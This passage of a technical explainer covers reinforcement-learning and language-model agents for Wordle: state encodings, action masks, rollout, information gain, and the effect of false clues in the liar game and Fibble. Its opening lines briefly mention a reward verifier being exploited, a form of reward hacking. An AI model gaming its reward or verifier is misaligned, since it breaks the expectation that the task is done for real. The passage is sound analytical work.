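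Limiting the size of rewards rules out the heavy-tailed problem, and a verifier that gives only 0 or 1 limits them automatically. But a limit doesn't prevent exploitation in general, since Egashira and colleagues' "python" flaw involved no reward above 1. A limit can also distort the goal when the true rewards are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program. If its designer capped large and ruinous losses at the same value, the program would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

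## Action spaces for word-guessing games

A policy can learn only from actions it produces. In a word-guessing game, the designer decides which guesses the agent can produce and how its network represents them. Wordle is convenient for studying these choices because a program can generate any number of games with true clues and correct rewards.

### Describing the game to the agent

Bhambri and colleagues point out that if every clue is true, the list of answers that still fit can replace the whole history of guesses and colours. The agent then needs only that list and the number of guesses left.

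A neural network needs the state of the game as a row of numbers. Andrew Ho described a hobby project in *Wordle Solving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and later, more fully, in Weights & Biases' *Solving Wordle with Reinforcement Learning*. His network received 417 numbers. One is the number of guesses left, 26 show which letters the agent has tried, and 390 show whether each letter is certain, possible or impossible in each of the five positions.

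This description is compact, but it loses information about repeated letters. When the secret word is GUARD and the agent guesses DRAMA, Ho's program marks A as impossible in the fifth position only, so AWARD still looks possible.

In the student project *Reward and Exploration Strategies for Solving Wordle with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, White, Cohen and Tsung (2022) first gave their network the letters and colours on the board. They later replaced these with one number for each word, set to 1 if the word still fit the clues and 0 if it didn't. The game program did the elimination, so the network only had to choose a word.

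### One output for each word

The simplest way to represent the guesses is to have the network output one score for each allowed word. A softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The full game needs 12,972 outputs, each with its own weights in the last layer, so that layer learns nothing about CRATE from a good result for CRANE. An agent that guessed at random for 100,000 games of six guesses would try each word only about 46 times, in many different situations.

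White and colleagues used this representation. With 100 words and the board as input, their best agent won about 40% of games after about 175,000 games. When they switched to the list of fitting words and added an initial training phase that rewarded any guess on that list, the agent won every game. Both changes may have contributed.

With 500 words, the same method won about 65% of games, and only about 60% of the agent's guesses fitted the clues. One difficulty is that the network has no built-in link between the input and output that stand for the same word, for example its 37th input and 37th output, so it has to learn that connection separately for every word.

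On the full list, White and colleagues reported success rates of 97% to 98%, but they counted a game as won once only one word still fitted the feedback. By that standard, even random guessing wins about 70% of games. An agent that used all six guesses to narrow the list would also have none left to enter the word. White and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are not comparable with Ho's.

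### Scoring a word by its letters

Ho's network has only 130 outputs, one for each of the 26 letters in each of the five positions. A word's score is the sum of the outputs for its letters:

$$\text{score}(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{i,\,w_i}$$

Here w_i is the word's i-th letter and z is the network's output for that letter in that position. Ho's program computes the sum by encoding each word as 130 zeros and ones, with a 1 for the letter in each position, and taking the dot product with the outputs. It scores only words on the allowed list, so the agent can't guess an invalid word.

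Suppose the agent has guessed DRAMA and received the colours it would get if the answer were GUARD. BOARD, HEARD, HOARD and BEARD also fit those colours. The outputs below are invented examples.

| Word | 1st letter | 2nd letter | A, R and D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOARD | B 0.6 | O 0.8 | 1.5 + 1.2 + 1.4 | 5.5 |
| HEARD | H 0.4 | E 0.9 | 1.5 + 1.2 + 1.4 | 5.4 |
| HOARD | H 0.4 | O 0.8 | 1.5 + 1.2 + 1.4 | 5.3 |
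| BEARD | B 0.6 | E 0.9 | 1.5 + 1.2 + 1.4 | 5.6 |

The agent can rank HOARD without having tried it, because it has learned about H from HEARD and about O from BOARD. If guessing HEARD works well, training raises the outputs for its five letters, which also raises the scores of other words that share them.

The sum also restricts the ranking, because a letter's contribution can't depend on the rest of the word. BOARD and HEARD together use the same letters in the same positions as HOARD and BEARD, so both pairs must have the same total, here 10.9. No set of outputs can therefore rank both BOARD and HEARD above both HOARD and BEARD.

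The expected number of green tiles is a sum over positions, and Anderson and Meyer found that SAREE has the highest such sum. Its second E counts in full because it too may turn green. But a repeated letter reveals less about the secret word than a new one would, and the best opening guess, SALET, has five different letters.

Even with this restriction, the agent can choose any word. If the outputs are 1 for a word's letters and 0 for all others, that word scores 5 and every other word scores at most 4. In principle, policy-gradient training can therefore produce the best guess in every situation. The sum limits Q-learning more seriously, because there a word's score has to equal the expected future reward from guessing it.

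### Training in stages

Ho trained the network with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy-gradient method in which a second output predicts the baseline. With 100 words, the agent needed 500,000 to 700,000 games to win about 96% of the time. With 1,000 words, it needed about five million games to win over 99%.

Training on the full list failed from scratch, even after millions of games, but succeeded when Ho started from the network that had learned the 1,000-word game. The 130 outputs made this easy because they mean the same thing for any vocabulary. A network with one output per word would have needed about 12,000 new, untrained outputs.

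The agent still struggled with words such as PIZZA, so Ho drew one training game in ten from its recent losses. This cut its loss rate from 2% to 1%. In those replayed games, he also made the agent enter the secret word if it hadn't found it by the fifth guess, which halved the losses again. Ho wrote in his account for Weights & Biases that the final agent had played about 20 million games, won about 99.5% of the time and averaged about 3.9 guesses. In the summary of his earlier account, he gave a win rate of about 99%, and elsewhere in it he reported 98% with an average of 4.13 guesses for a model still in training.

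Twenty million games is over 8,600 for each possible answer. Ho trained on the same 2,315 answers that the official game used, so his win rate doesn't show how well the agent would find answers it never saw in training. However, the agent moved successfully from 1,000 words to the full list, which suggests that much of its knowledge transfers.

### Learned encodings and larger action spaces

Ho suggests replacing the zeros and ones with encodings that the network learns. The deep reinforcement relevance network, used for text adventure games, applies a similar idea. One network encodes the description of the situation and another encodes the text of each possible action. The agent scores an action by comparing the two encodings, for example with a dot product. It can therefore score a command it has never seen, such as "open the red door", if it has learned about similar ones.

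A computer can quickly score every word in a vocabulary as small as Wordle's, but scoring every action becomes slow when there are millions, as in some recommendation systems. The Wolpertinger method has the policy output a point in the encoding space, finds the nearest real actions, and uses a second network to estimate the values of only those actions. The method depends on similar actions having nearby encodings. Ho's encoding places BOARD and HOARD close together, which helps with predicting colours but is less useful when the agent needs a guess that tests different letters.

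### Spelling out a guess

An agent can also choose one letter for each position without consulting a word list. *Solving Wordle Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Patil and colleagues), another student project, used this approach with the same 130 outputs. It applied a separate softmax to the 26 letters in each position instead of adding the scores for each word.

Only about one in 900 of the 26⁵ (about 11.9 million) five-letter strings is an allowed guess. Choosing each letter independently makes invalid guesses likely, even when the policy favors letters from good words. For example, a policy that gives equal probability to the letters of BOARD and READY in each position can produce 16 equally likely strings, including the non-words BOADY and ROADD.

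Kumar and colleagues' agent won about 80% of games with words of four, five or six letters, but it took many guesses and often broke the rules by guessing strings that aren't words. They suggest that guessing such strings helped the agent, because it could test combinations of useful letters that don't appear together in any word. The real game rejects these guesses, so the 80% isn't comparable with the win rates of agents that use a word list.

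Kumar and colleagues' version with a word list did well with 10 to 1,000 words but poorly on the full vocabulary. This is weak evidence against Ho's representation, since Ho's agent also failed on the full list until he trained it in stages. Kumar and colleagues tried to remove unsuitable words after each guess, but their version sometimes repeated a wrong guess, so the program can't have removed every word that conflicted with the clues.

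If the agent instead chooses the letters in order, a program can block any letter that doesn't continue an allowed word, such as another Q after QU. In one experiment in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025), a language model built its guess one letter at a time. This game was different and more informative because it returned a clue after each letter, so the model could use the first letter's colour when choosing the second.

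### Masks, and guesses that cannot win

A mask removes actions from consideration before the agent chooses. If m_w is 1 for a permitted word and 0 for any other, the policy becomes

$$\pi(w \mid s) = \frac{m_w\, e^{\text{score}(w)}}{\sum_v m_v\, e^{\text{score}(v)}}$$

An action mask can allow every word in the dictionary or only words that fit all the clues so far. The agent never tries a word the mask excludes, so training doesn't have to teach it to avoid that word.

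Masking out words that don't fit the earlier feedback makes the game much easier. White and colleagues tested a program that does no learning. It opens with AUDIO and then picks at random from the answers that still fit. It won 99.8% of games with an average of 4.04 guesses. Ho's agent averaged slightly fewer guesses but lost more often. Its task was harder because it had to choose from about 13,000 words and learn which could be answers, while White and colleagues' program had the answer list.

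The best guess may be a word that cannot be the answer. Suppose the only answers left are FIGHT, LIGHT, MIGHT, NIGHT, RIGHT and SIGHT. A wrong guess from this list eliminates only itself. FORMS can't be the answer, but it tests four of the six first letters at once. If the F, R, M or S is coloured, the agent knows the answer. If all five tiles are grey, only LIGHT and NIGHT remain.

| Guesses left | Chance of winning, trying the six words in turn | Chance of winning, starting with FORMS |
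|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 83% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% |

A mask allowing only words that fit the feedback would remove FORMS. This does no harm with one guess left, but FORMS is the best choice with two or three left.

Wordle's optional hard mode gives a rough idea of how much restricting the allowed guesses hurts performance. It requires every guess to keep the green letters in place and include the yellow ones. A mask that allows only words consistent with all the feedback so far is stricter, because it also rules out grey letters and yellow letters in positions where they have already failed. Bhambri and colleagues give these average numbers of guesses for games that open with SALET.

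| Method | Ordinary game | Hard mode |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum information gain | 3.611 | 3.608 |
| Rollout from information gain | 3.435 | 3.523 |
| Optimal strategy | 3.421 | 3.508 |

With the restriction, the optimal strategy needs about 0.09 more guesses, while the information-gain method needs no more than before. A mask can therefore help an agent while it plays badly but hinder it once it plays well.

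### Information gain

The information-gain method chooses the guess that is expected to reduce uncertainty the most. With m equally likely answers, the uncertainty, or entropy, is log₂ m bits. If a guess divides them into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, one for each possible row of colours, the expected gain is

$$\log_2 m - \sum_j \frac{n_j}{m}\log_2 n_j$$

For the six words ending in IGHT, the uncertainty is 2.58 bits. Guessing FORMS splits them into four groups of one and one group of two, for a gain of 2.25 bits. Guessing FIGHT splits them into one group of one and one group of five, for a gain of 0.65 bits.

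This calculation ignores the chance of winning immediately. If only LIGHT and NIGHT remain, guessing either one gains one bit, as does any other word that distinguishes them. Guessing LIGHT first takes 1.5 guesses on average, while testing a third word first always takes two. Hard mode rules out some of these unnecessary tests, which may be why the method did no worse there.

### Choosing a strategy or looking ahead

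Another way to shrink the action space is to let the agent choose a strategy instead of a word. Anderson and Meyer gave their agent five strategies. It could guess a random word, take the next word from one of two fixed lists, avoid letters that had turned grey, or use all the clues. The agent saw only how many green and yellow tiles its last guess had produced. It won 64.8% of 10,000 games.

*Wordle ML Project*, a student project by Hoffman (2026), got much better results from the same idea. Its agent had only about 19 states to learn, won 99.0% of games and averaged 3.651 guesses. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Hoffman's agent could guess only the 2,315 possible answers and had a different set of strategies to choose from. The strategies available to an agent of this kind limit how well it can play.

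Rollout starts from a single strategy, the base heuristic, and improves on it by simulation. For a possible next guess u and each answer m that still fits, the program plays out the game as if m were the secret word, guessing u first and then following the base heuristic. It counts the guesses needed, Q(m, u), and averages them:

$$\hat Q(u) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} Q(m, u)$$

M is the list of answers that fit. The program then makes the guess with the lowest average and repeats the calculation after the next clue.

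Suppose the base heuristic tries the remaining words in alphabetical order. When the six words ending in IGHT remain, starting with FIGHT takes 3.5 guesses on average, while starting with FORMS and then following the heuristic takes 2.17. So rollout chooses FORMS, which the heuristic would never choose. To save time, Bhambri and colleagues simulated only the ten guesses that the base heuristic scored highest at each turn. Simulating 100 improved the results only slightly.

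Rollout from information gain needed only 0.4% more guesses than the optimal strategy. It also worked well from a much worse heuristic, which tries to maximise the chance of winning on the next guess. In hard mode, with SALET as the opening word, this heuristic averaged 5.87 guesses and rollout reduced that to 3.54. Bhambri and colleagues compare rollout to one step of Newton's method, which can get close to an equation's solution even from a rough first estimate.

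Unlike Ho's agent, rollout needs no training, but it needs the rules and the answer list to simulate games. It is still practical when an exact solution would take too much computation. Bhambri and colleagues used it for a six-letter version of the game, where it reduced the average number of guesses with RABIES as the opening word from 3.23 to 3.09. If some answers were more likely than others, the program could weight the simulated games by those probabilities.

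The number of possible sequences of guesses and colours greatly overstates Wordle's difficulty. With 12,972 words and 243 colour patterns per turn, there are nearly 10³⁹ sequences of six turns, though most can never occur. Hoffman's rollout program reached just 331 distinct states while solving all 2,315 words. That count must leave out the simplest positions, since a fixed strategy needs at least one state for each word it guesses. Even so, good play visits very little of the space that a learning agent might explore.

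### Win rates with true clues

The table compares the methods. The second column gives the number of words that the agent could guess and the number of possible answers.

| Method | Guesses / answers | Training games | Win rate | Mean guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal strategy | 12,972 / 2,315 | none | 100% | 3.421 |
| Rollout, Bhambri and colleagues | 12,972 / 2,315 | none | – | 3.435 |
| Rollout, Hoffman (student) | 2,315 / 2,315 | none | 100% | 3.477 |
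| Letter frequencies, Hoffman (student) | 2,315 / 2,315 | none | 100% | 3.575 |
| Choice of strategy, Hoffman (student) | 2,315 / 2,315 | tens of thousands | 99.0% | 3.651 |
| Q-learning with a teacher, Hoffman (student) | 2,315 / 2,315 | 20,000 | 97.7% | 3.678 |
| Q-learning alone, Hoffman (student) | 2,315 / 2,315 | tens of thousands | 67.2% | 4.582 |
| A2C in stages, Ho (hobby) | about 13,000 / 2,315 | about 20 million | about 99.5% | about 3.9 |
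| A2C, Ho (hobby) | 1,000 / 1,000 | about 5 million | over 99% | 3.5 |
| List of fitting words as input, White and colleagues (student) | 100 / 100 | – | 100% | 3.05 |
| List of fitting words as input, White and colleagues (student) | 500 / 500 | – | about 65% | – |
| Random fitting word, White and colleagues (student) | 2,310 / 2,310 | none | 99.8% | 4.04 |
| Choice of strategy, Anderson and Meyer | 12,972 / 2,315 | 10,000 | 64.8% | – |

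None of the learned agents beat a simple program that scores words by letter frequency. A smaller vocabulary makes the game easier, so White and colleagues' average of 3.05 guesses with a 100-word vocabulary doesn't mean their agent played better than the optimal strategy for the full game.

Hoffman's two Q-learning agents used deep Q-networks (DQN) with Ho's 130 outputs to estimate the value of each guess. The teacher, a rollout program, chose the exploratory guesses, and the agent received a bonus for matching it. The improvement from 67.2% to 97.7% suggests that poor exploration was a bigger obstacle than the additive score. But rules outside the network contributed to the better agent's success by automatically entering the last word that fit and blocking repeated guesses.

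Ho's own attempt at DQN also failed on the full game. White and colleagues blame the way DQN learns from a random mixture of past games, since these have different secret words. This explanation is doubtful, because an agent that doesn't know the secret word has to average over the possible ones anyway.

### Free text from a language model

A language model writes its guess as text, so its action space contains every string it can produce. It starts with a large English vocabulary and can reason about the clues before it answers. But its outputs aren't restricted to a fixed list, so it can give guesses that break the rules.

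In an example from *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026), the secret word is GRIND. After guessing SLATE and CRANE, the model correctly identifies that R and N are in the right positions. It then guesses RINGER, which has six letters and puts both R and N in the wrong places. Language models process text in tokens, which often contain several letters, and this can make it hard for them to spell words and track letter positions. The Wordle prompt in *PilotRL* (2025) asks for spaces between the letters, as in "s h i r e", and gives the clue in the same form.

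Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten kinds of tasks, including Wordle. The model played 20 games for each secret word, and training then favoured quick wins over slow wins and losses. They used 1,515 words for training and 800 others for testing, a better test of generalisation than Ho's. Success rates rose on all ten kinds of tasks, by an average of 47% relative to the original rates.

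In their tests, an answer in the wrong format counted as a failure. Some other designs reward only the result. *Playpen* (2025) used GRPO with a reward of 1 if the model found the word within six turns and 0 otherwise. The Wordle task in *Towards Trustworthy Multi-Turn LLM Agents via Behavioral Guidance* (2025) gives 100 for finding the word and 0 for a loss.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, gave their Qwen3 models ten guesses per game and three attempts at each task. The reward was the number of successful attempts. A transcript that exceeded the length limit earned zero, so a model could lose its reward by reasoning for too long. The prompt asked for the secret five-letter word but didn't require every guess to be a dictionary word. They tested the models on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind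 instead of Wordle to see whether the skill transferred to new games.

When the whole game gets a single reward, GRPO gives every guess in a winning transcript the same positive advantage, including any invalid or wasteful ones. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* compares guesses more directly by having the model continue in two different ways from a position in one of the first three rounds, then training it to prefer the higher-scoring continuation. The score rewards winning and speed, and penalizes guesses that are repeated, invalid, the wrong length or inconsistent with the clues.

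The deduction for inconsistent guesses acts as a soft mask. It discourages RINGER, but it would also discourage FORMS, even when FORMS gives the best chance of winning. Whether the model learns to make such guesses anyway depends on how large the deduction is compared with the reward for winning.

A penalty for invalid guesses also has to be chosen carefully. *MAGE* (2026), a training method for several kinds of tasks, gives a reward of 10 for a win and −10 for a loss, with a penalty of 0.5 for invalid actions. If a Wordle program used these numbers and still returned clues for invalid strings, an invalid guess would be worthwhile whenever it raised the chance of winning by more than 2.5 percentage points. The real game avoids this by rejecting invalid guesses without giving a clue.

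Some word games have a much smaller set of valid guesses. The clue-and-guess game in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) shows the model a board of words, and the reward penalises guesses that aren't on it. Many text adventure games also have a fixed list of valid commands. Tajwar and colleagues found one collection of such games difficult to use because its program had to match the model's free text to a command on the list.

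### When a word leaves the list

Checking that a guess is in the dictionary doesn't involve the clues, but masks that allow only fitting words depend on them. So do White and colleagues' list of zeros and ones and the list of answers that rollout uses for its simulations. Ho's 417 numbers also depend on the clues, because a single grey tile is enough to mark a letter as impossible in a position.

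The clues and the mask must also follow the same rules. Tajwar and colleagues used a program to generate clues because GPT-4o-mini made mistakes. In their sample clue, the secret word is TOAST and the guess is BOOST. The clue marks the first O as correctly placed and the second as a letter that "exists in the target word but in a different position". Under Wordle's rules the second O would be grey, since TOAST has only one. A mask that treated it as an ordinary yellow letter would remove TOAST from the list, because a yellow second O would mean the word has two Os. Masks and candidate lists both depend on every clue being true.

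## False clues in word-guessing games and their effect on win rates

An agent needs more clues to find the secret word when some are false, and it has to use a different rule to eliminate words. Mathematicians studied both problems in a simpler guessing game decades before Wordle.

### One lie in a million

In the Rényi–Ulam game, one player thinks of a number and the other tries to find it with yes–no questions, knowing that a few answers may be lies. Alfréd Rényi described a version in 1961, and Stanisław Ulam later proposed the game independently. *Propositional dynamic logic for searching games with errors* (2014) recounts that Ulam asked how many questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if one or two answers may be false.

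Without lies, 20 questions are enough, because each can halve the remaining numbers and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. If one answer may be a lie, the player could ask every question twice, and a third time if the answers differ, but this can take 41 questions. Andrzej Pelc first proved that the minimum is 25. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short proof.

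The lower bound comes from counting. With q questions, there are 2^q possible sequences of answers. Each number can produce q + 1 of them, one with no lie and one for each question that might get the false answer. If two numbers could produce the same sequence, the player could not tell them apart, so a strategy that always works for n numbers needs

$$n(q+1) \le 2^q$$

For a million numbers, 24 questions are too few, because 25 million is more than 2²⁴, which is about 16.8 million. With 25 questions, the comparison is between 26 million and 2²⁵, which is larger at about 33.6 million. If two answers may be false, each number can produce 1 + q + q(q − 1)/2 sequences of answers to q questions, and the same calculation shows that at least 29 questions are needed.

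Osthus and Watkinson's strategy first asks for each of the number's 20 binary digits. One number then agrees with every answer, and 20 others contradict exactly one. Five questions remain to separate these 21 numbers. If the first number is correct, six sequences of answers are possible, because there may be no lie or a lie in any one of the five answers. Each of the other 20 numbers allows only one sequence, because the lie has already been told. The total of 26 is within the 32 sequences that five yes-or-no questions allow.

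The next question is whether the secret is the first number or one of 11 of the others. A "yes" leaves those 12 numbers, which can produce 5 + 11 = 16 answer sequences, the most that four questions allow. A "no" leaves ten numbers that each contradict one answer. The lie must then have already happened, so ordinary halving finishes the search. A simpler strategy in *Efficient Online Algorithmic Strategies for Several Two-Player Games* (2013) takes 26 questions.

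In all of these strategies, the player counts how many answers each number contradicts and eliminates a number only when that count exceeds the limit on lies. The same kind of count works for coloured clues.

*Coins and Logic* (2018) discusses finding a fake coin with a balance scale that may give one false result. A weighing can tip left, tip right or balance, so w weighings have 3^w possible records. Each coin can account for 2w + 1 of them, because there is one record with no false result and any of the w results could be false in two ways. With an accurate scale, three weighings are enough to find one light coin among 27. If one result may be false, at least six are needed, because 27(2w + 1) cannot exceed 3^w.

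Such bounds show what is impossible, but players cannot always reach them. *On the Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game* (2017) notes that the best strategies generally need questions about arbitrary sets of numbers. It proves that in the game with three lies, questions about sets of at most four intervals are enough to match those strategies. A Wordle player has less freedom, because a guess can divide the words only by its letters.

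### Wordle with a false tile

Fibble is a version of Wordle in which exactly one of the five tiles in every row shows a false colour. According to a reader's comment under Space-Biff!'s *Stranger than Documentary* (2023), Koni and Richard Garfield created it, and the game picks the false clue at random. *Lirdle* (2023), a similar game, also gives one randomly chosen tile a wrong colour. A wrong guess can therefore show five greens. If the secret word is HOARD and the player tries BOARD, only the first tile should be grey, but the game may falsely show it as green. The player then learns that the guess was wrong only because the game continues.

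In the board game Fiction, a human opponent called the lie-brarian chooses which mark is false. Meeple Mountain describes the two-player contest as "a quiet grappling" in which each player tries to anticipate the other.

It matters who chooses the lie, as a repeated guess shows. In ordinary Wordle, repeating a guess is pointless. If a game picks a new random lie each time, repeating a guess usually identifies the true colours almost completely:

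- In 80% of cases, the two lies fall on different tiles. The rows then differ in two places, and only two true rows are possible.
- In 10%, the lies fall on the same tile but show different colours, so the third colour must be the right one.
- In the remaining 10%, the two rows are identical, and ten true rows are still possible.

An opponent who chooses the lies can simply show the same row again, so the repeated guess reveals nothing.

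### A filter that expects lies

The usual filter keeps a word only if it would have produced exactly the colours shown. In Fibble, one tile in each row is false, so the filter removes the secret word after the first row of every game. A program that guesses only words that pass this filter can therefore win only with its first guess.

The right filter counts mismatches. Let d(a, r) be the number of tiles in which two rows of colours differ. If every row has exactly L false tiles, the set of possible answers after n guesses is

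$$C_L = \bigcap_{i=1}^{n} \{\, s \in S : d(a(g_i, s),\, r_i) = L \,\}$$

As before, a(gᵢ, s) is the true row for guess gᵢ if s is the secret word. The displayed row rᵢ now includes the false tiles. When L = 0, this is the ordinary filter. The program must also remove any word it has already guessed without winning.

Suppose the secret word is again GUARD and the player tries DRAMA, but the game falsely displays the last tile as yellow.

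| Word | True row for DRAMA | Mismatches | Usual filter | Fibble filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD | yellow, yellow, green, grey, grey | 1 | removes | keeps |
| BOARD | yellow, yellow, green, grey, grey | 1 | removes | keeps |
| READY | yellow, yellow, green, grey, grey | 1 | removes | keeps |
| AWARD | yellow, yellow, green, grey, yellow | 0 | keeps | removes |
| DIARY | green, yellow, green, grey, grey | 2 | removes | removes |

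AWARD fits the displayed colours perfectly, which proves that it is not the answer.

The filter also works against an opponent who chooses the lies, since it requires only that their number be fixed. If all words were equally likely at the start and the lies are random, the remaining words stay equally likely. A human opponent may prefer certain lies, which can make some of the remaining words more likely than others.

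### When any tile may be false

A game could instead make each tile false independently with probability p. A row might then contain no false tiles or several, so no word can be ruled out for certain by its colours. The agent has to keep a probability for every word. If a false tile is equally likely to show either wrong colour, a word with d mismatches would have produced the displayed row with probability

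$$(1-p)^{5-d}\left(\frac{p}{2}\right)^{d}$$

The agent multiplies each word's probability by this number, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. At p = 0.1, each mismatch divides a word's probability by 0.9/0.05 = 18 relative to words without that mismatch.

This example uses the same five words, equally likely at first, and the same false last tile for DRAMA. The player then guesses WAGER and gets accurate feedback: grey, yellow, yellow, grey, yellow.

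| Word | Mismatches, DRAMA | Probability after DRAMA | Mismatches, WAGER | Probability after WAGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD | 1 | 4.7% | 0 | 89.5% |
| BOARD | 1 | 4.7% | 1 | 5.0% |
| READY | 1 | 4.7% | 2 | 0.3% |
| AWARD | 0 | 85.5% | 2 | 5.0% |
| DIARY | 2 | 0.3% | 1 | 0.3% |

After the guess DRAMA, the agent assigns a high probability to AWARD, which is the wrong word. One true row corrects this error, because GUARD then has one mismatch in total and AWARD has two. The usual filter would have kept only AWARD after the first row and no words after the second.

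Strict filtering fails quickly even when only one tile in ten is false. The secret word remains a candidate after one row with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and after three rows with probability 0.9¹⁵, or 21%. The best strategy for ordinary Wordle wins every game, usually after two or three rows of clues. At this error rate, it would reach the answer by its normal route in about 35% of games that need two rows and 21% of those that need three.

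A looser filter could keep every word with at most three mismatches in the first 15 tiles. It would keep the secret word 94% of the time, but also many more wrong words.

The agent doesn't need to know p exactly to rank the words. If the words start out equally likely, the one with the fewest mismatches is the most probable for any p below two thirds. At two thirds, all three colours are equally likely whatever the truth is, so the clues carry no information, which is equivalent to J = 0 for a verifier. Above two thirds, a mismatch makes a word more probable. A wrong value of p still affects how confident the agent is, and an overconfident agent may guess the top-ranked word when it should test others.

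These rules also suggest how to adapt the networks designed for true clues. White and colleagues' list of zeros and ones still works for Fibble if the new filter produces it. If errors are independent, a network could instead receive the total number of mismatches for each word. Ho's encoding is harder to adapt because it does not record how much evidence there was.

### How much information lies remove

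A row of five tiles has 3⁵ = 243 possible colourings. If L tiles are false, there are C(5, L) ways to choose them and two wrong colours for each, so every true row can appear as C(5, L) × 2^L different displayed rows. This is the counting argument from the Rényi–Ulam game. With n rows, there are 243ⁿ possible displays, and each of the 2,315 words can produce (C(5, L) × 2^L)ⁿ of them. For the player to be certain of the word, these sets must not overlap, which requires

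$$n \ge \frac{\log 2315}{\log\left(\dfrac{243}{C(5,L)\,2^L}\right)}$$

Finding one word among 2,315 takes 11.2 bits of information. The last column of the table comes from a smaller problem, explained below.

| False tiles per row (L) | Displays for each true row | Most information per row | Minimum rows for 2,315 words | Chance of winning the six-word game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.9 bits | 2 | 83% |
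| 1 | 10 | 4.6 bits | 3 | 62% |
| 2 | 40 | 2.6 bits | 5 | 48% |
| 3 | 80 | 1.6 bits | 7 | 40% |
| 4 | 80 | 1.6 bits | 7 | 40% |
| 5 | 32 | 2.9 bits | 4 | 50% |

The minimum is the number of guesses needed to identify the word. The player then has to enter it, so a guaranteed win takes at least one more guess, or at least eight in total with three or four false tiles. The actual number is higher because no guess divides the words evenly among all 243 colourings. With true clues, the formula allows a guaranteed win in three guesses, but the best known strategy sometimes needs five.

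In the earlier game, the player has two guesses left and six possible words, all ending in IGHT. Guessing two of them in turn still wins 33% of the time when tiles are false, because a wrong guess produces the same true row whichever other word is the answer. Starting with FORMS still does better. With one random lie, each word can produce ten displayed rows, so there are 60 equally likely combinations of word and row, but only 37 distinct rows. The second guess can be right for only one word per row, so the chance of winning is 37/60, or 62%.

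Fibble's false tile can also reverse the meaning of a clue. If FORMS shows five grey tiles in ordinary Wordle, the answer could be LIGHT or NIGHT. In Fibble, the same row rules out both words, because one grey tile must be false and the answer must therefore contain a letter from FORMS.

The game becomes easier again at five lies because the player knows that every tile is false. Each displayed colour then rules out one possibility and leaves two, so a green tile means the true colour is yellow or grey. This is still less information than a true row gives. In a yes–no game, by contrast, an opponent who always lies is as helpful as one who never does, since the player can reverse each answer.

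Three and four lies per row are the hardest because their error rates are closest to two thirds, the rate at which independent clues would be useless. Fibble's rows still carry some information at those rates because the player knows exactly how many tiles are false. Knowing the number also helps at lower error rates. A row with exactly one false tile can provide up to 4.6 bits, while a row whose tiles are each false 20% of the time, which also averages one false tile, can provide only up to 3.3.

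### Language models in the Fibble arenas

Chang Liu runs public arenas in which selected language models play daily puzzles of Wordle and five versions of Fibble, which have one to five false tiles per row. *WORDLE Arena for LLMs* reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, consistently beat other models when the clues are true. According to *FIBBLE Arena for LLMs*, win rates fall sharply with one false tile per row, even though the models get eight guesses instead of six.

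Most models' win rates fall much further with two false tiles. *FIBBLE2 Arena for LLMs* reports that win rates tend to collapse even for models that had learned to cope with one false tile. With three or four, most models have won no games, and some partly recover with five. Reasoning models such as o3 and GPT-5 were slow and still did badly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro held up longer. Newer models have since appeared, so these results do not show how today's strongest models would play.

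*FIBBLE Arena for LLMs* attributes the drop to the models forming a theory from the first clues and failing to revise it when later clues conflict. It also cites the growing number of possibilities a player must consider. After N rows, the false tiles could be arranged in 5^N ways with one lie per row (3,125 after five rows), or 10^N ways with two lies per row (100,000 after five rows).

A program can avoid going through these combinations by checking each word against each row and counting the mismatches, which takes only 11,575 comparisons for 2,315 words and five rows. *FIBBLE3 Arena for LLMs* describes the task with three lies as deciding which two tiles to trust, and *FIBBLE4 Arena for LLMs* recommends looking for the one true tile when there are four lies. The program never has to identify which tiles are true or false. The difficulty for a language model is applying such a rule reliably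 to thousands of words in text.

Even a perfect player would show part of the drop, because the original guess limits left little room for error. All five versions of Fibble allowed eight guesses. Liu later raised the limits for two or more lies, so each version now allows at least five guesses more than the minimum in the previous table. The last two columns compare the most information a player could receive before the final guess with the 11.2 bits needed to find the word.

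| False tiles per row | Old limit | New limit | Available ÷ needed, old | Available ÷ needed, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

To be sure of winning under the old limits, a player facing three or four lies would have needed almost perfectly informative guesses, which no real word list allows. The ratios fall sharply at two lies, are lowest at three and four, and recover at five, and the models' win rates show the same pattern. The new limits reduce the differences but do not remove them, because five extra guesses provide far less information when more tiles are false.

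The pattern alone therefore doesn't show that lies are especially hard for language models. A program using the right filter could play the same puzzles under the same limits, and the gap between its win rate and the models' would measure how much poor reasoning lowers theirs. The drop in win rate from no lies to one is better evidence of a weakness, because the ratio is still 2.9 there.

The leaderboards still include games played under the old limits, so they mix two levels of difficulty. Each model also plays only one puzzle a day in each arena, or about 30 games a month, so the win rates are uncertain.

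### False clues in play and in training

The models in these arenas aren't trained on the games they play there. A false clue can make a model lose the current game, but it doesn't change the model's parameters or affect how it plays the next day's puzzle. In training, a flipped reward changes the parameters, and the damage can last after the verifier is repaired.

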